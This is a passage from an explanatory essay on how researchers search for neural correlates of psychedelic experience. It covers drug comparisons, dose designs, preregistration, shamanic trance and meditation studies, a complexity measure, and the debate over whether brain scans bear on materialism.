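One remedy is to compare drugs that act on different receptors. If two such drugs cause similar experiences, the brain changes they share are better candidates for the neural correlates of those experiences than changes caused by only one of the drugs. If a drug with very different effects on the mind produces the same brain change, that change is unlikely to be what makes an experience psychedelic. Comparing LSD with psilocybin or mescaline does not help much, because all three activate the serotonin 2A receptor. Yaden and colleagues cite a finding that a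 selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor, a common type of antidepressant, changes connectivity in ways similar to MDMA and the classic psychedelics. People do not have visions on these antidepressants, so the shared changes cannot be sufficient for a psychedelic experience.

Giving the same person several doses would also help, because it removes differences in how people use rating scales. Suppose a low dose weakens a person's alpha rhythm as much as a high dose does, but only the high dose dissolves their sense of self. Then a weaker alpha rhythm could not be enough for ego dissolution. But if alpha and the sense of self changed together at every dose, the result would be ambiguous, because the amount of drug in the blood could be causing both changes.

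Ratings given during the scan, like those in the Imperial College LSD study, rely less on memory, but judging an experience and pressing a button also involve brain activity. Paßler argues that people are good at comparing vivid experiences under normal conditions, but this may not hold for someone on LSD.

Preregistration makes chance correlations less likely. A team publishes in advance which brain measure it will compare with which rating, so it runs one test instead of 1,496. With 20 people, the correlation required for significance falls from 0.79 back to 0.44. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, the team would need about 85 people, more than took part in the Monash study. A preregistered correlation can still reflect a prerequisite of the experience or a common cause such as arousal. *History repeating*, which discusses common problems in psychedelic research,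 treats such possibilities as rival explanations and attributes them partly to missing control groups and volunteers who can tell what they have taken.

### Similar experiences without a drug

If people can reach a similar state without a drug, researchers can look for brain changes that do not depend on the drug's other effects. Huels, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Correlates of the Shamanic State of Consciousness*, tried this with shamanic trance, which practitioners can enter by listening to repetitive drumming. They recorded EEG from 18 experienced practitioners and 19 people with no trance experience while they listened to 25 minutes of recorded drumming with their eyes closed. Both groups also listened to classical music, during which the practitioners were told not to enter a trance.

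During the drumming, the practitioners scored higher than the control group on eight of the eleven subscales. They also scored higher than 327 people from earlier psilocybin experiments on unity, spiritual experience, insight and complex imagery. But their EEGs did not look like those of people on psychedelics. The practitioners' alpha rhythm was no weaker than the control group's, and their overall signal diversity did not reliably differ. Activity at 30 to 45 cycles per second was stronger and less diverse, and people with less diverse activity in this range reported more insight.

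If the trance and the psilocybin experience are alike, neither a weaker alpha rhythm nor greater signal diversity can be necessary for them. But similar scores are weak evidence of similar experiences. The practitioners expected a trance and knew when they were supposed to have one. The earlier psilocybin data included low doses and, probably, sessions with open eyes. The control group rested while the practitioners tried to heal an absent client.

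The link with insight is also uncertain. Huels and colleagues correlated the seven EEG measures that differed between the groups during drumming with the eight subscales that differed. Four of the 56 correlations were significant, and about three would be expected by chance. They call these results exploratory and accept that muscle activity, which they did not record, may have contaminated the fastest rhythms.

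Even if two methods produced exactly the same experience, this would not prove that the differences in brain activity were irrelevant, since one experience may have more than one sufficient correlate. Aru and colleagues proposed that the true correlate should stay stable when researchers evoke an experience in different ways, while its prerequisites and consequences change. According to *Using multivariate decoding to go beyond contrastive analyses*, this assumes that very different methods can evoke the same experience. That assumption is reasonable for the experience of seeing a picture on a screen, but much less certain for experiences evoked by a trance and by a dose of psilocybin.

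Meditation can produce the opposite kind of experience. *The Complex Brain Hypothesis* (Mago, Lopez-Sola and colleagues, 2026) discusses minimal phenomenal experiences, in which people remain awake but report little or no content. Several studies have found that signal diversity rises when experienced meditators reach such states through deep absorption in a single object. There are tentative signs of the same rise on 5-MeO-DMT, which can also produce an almost empty experience. If diversity rises both when experience becomes much richer and when it becomes nearly empty, it cannot be the correlate of richness. The trance study suggests the same, because its practitioners reported rich imagery without a measurable rise in overall diversity. However, these studies used different measures and different people, so this is not a clean test.

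Mago and colleagues, who include Carhart-Harris and Friston, accept that this is a problem for the entropic brain hypothesis. They propose that richness depends instead on complexity, which they define as how far the evidence moves the brain's beliefs away from its prior expectations. In bits, for a set of possibilities *x*:

complexity = Σ *Q*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub>(*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*))

Here *P* is the probability before the evidence and *Q* the probability after it. Suppose a person's brain has no firm expectation about whether a shadow is a face, so *P* is 0.5. On LSD, the brain gives small details a lot of weight and the probability of a face rises to 0.9, so the complexity is 0.53 bits. In deep absorption, the brain gives the same details almost no weight, so the probability stays at 0.5 and the complexity is 0. Expectations are loose in both states, which is why Mago and colleagues think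 entropy is high in both, but these expectations turn into content only on LSD.

This explains the puzzle, but it was designed to. Nobody can read a brain's probabilities from a recording, so researchers cannot yet measure complexity in this sense. Neither signal diversity nor PCI measures it. The hypothesis does predict that psychedelic states are more sensitive to disturbance than absorbed meditation, which researchers could test with magnetic pulses.

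Researchers can also combine the two methods. In *Default Mode Network Modulation by Psychedelics*, 38 long-term meditators on a retreat took psilocybin or a placebo and then meditated in the scanner. In the psilocybin group, people whose front and back default mode hubs became less coupled reported more positive ego dissolution. Both groups were meditating, so meditation alone cannot explain the difference between them. However, experienced meditators on a retreat may respond to psilocybin differently from other people.

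### Whether the scans count against materialism

In Scientific American's *Misreporting and Confirmation Bias in Psychedelic Research*, the philosopher Bernardo Kastrup and the neuroimaging researcher Edward Kelly argue that the scans are evidence against materialism (or physicalism), the view that brain activity is, or produces, the mind. They think that, if materialism were true, richer experience should come with more brain activity, but the scans mostly show less. Scanners detect clear increases in activity when people dream about something as dull as staring at a statue, so it would be odd if far richer visions came without any increase. They also consider the rise in signal diversity tiny, and do not see how randomness could explain experiences that are often highly structured and meaningful.

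They prefer an older idea, associated with Aldous Huxley, that the brain acts as a "reducing valve" and normally restricts a wider consciousness. On this view, a psychedelic expands experience by interfering with that restriction.

Seth, Schartner, Carhart-Harris and three colleagues replied in Scientific American. They say the early finding of reduced blood flow has not replicated well, and cite the later LSD study. They add that small changes in brain dynamics can have large effects on consciousness, and that they never claimed randomness explains the experience. They mainly argue that studies relating experience to brain states are "entirely irrelevant to this metaphysical question".

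In *Brain noise doesn't explain consciousness*, Kastrup has since repeated that psychedelics don't increase activity anywhere in the brain beyond measurement error. That claim does not fit the rise in blood flow to the visual cortex on LSD. He accepts that materialism could be compatible with an overall fall in activity if activity rose in the NCC. The dispute is therefore about whether a richer experience needs more activity somewhere in the brain.

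Materialists have no reason to agree that richer experience requires more brain activity. They hold that any difference in experience requires some difference in the brain, and that difference can be in the pattern of activity, just as a screen can give off the same amount of light whether it shows a photograph or a plain grey square. In a generalised epileptic seizure, huge numbers of neurons fire intensely and the person is unconscious. There is also a problem with the theory that the brain is a reducing valve that limits consciousness, because anaesthesia reduces brain activity too, and most people remember no expanded experience afterwards.

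Seth and his colleagues are right about their own studies, but "entirely irrelevant" is a little too strong as a general principle. If someone's experience changed while their brain stayed exactly the same, that would be strong evidence against materialism. No scan could establish that the brain had stayed the same, because each cube of tissue contains a vast number of neurons whose individual activity the scanner cannot detect. A perfect match between brain and experience would not prove materialism, because a dualist, who thinks that mind and matter are distinct, can hold that laws of nature link the two. According to *The No-Report Paradigm*, the word "correlates" is a deliberate way to avoid taking sides on such questions.

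### The hard problem and the easy ones

Yaden and colleagues use a related distinction, which Chalmers introduced in the 1990s. The "hard problem" of consciousness is to explain why physical processes come with experience at all. The "easy problems" are to explain particular abilities, such as attention, perception and the deliberate control of behaviour. They are called easy only because ordinary scientific methods could plausibly solve them. Yaden and colleagues' doubts about psychedelics concern only the hard problem.

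Their reason is that researchers can change the contents of someone's experience and ask about them, but only that person can observe that there is any experience there. Researchers can still search for the state NCC by accepting people's reports that they had an experience and looking for the brain processes that go with it. Chalmers treats what an NCC is, what it would explain, and whether consciousness is reducible to it as three separate questions.

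Some people come away from a psychedelic experience convinced they have learned what consciousness is. Yaden and colleagues point out that a feeling of having grasped something "more real" than ordinary life is common during the experience, and that such insights may be false. A drug can make someone feel certain of a belief whether or not it is true. In some groups, people who have taken psychedelics have moved away from materialist beliefs, but a survey of philosophy professors found no association between psychedelic use and non-materialist views.
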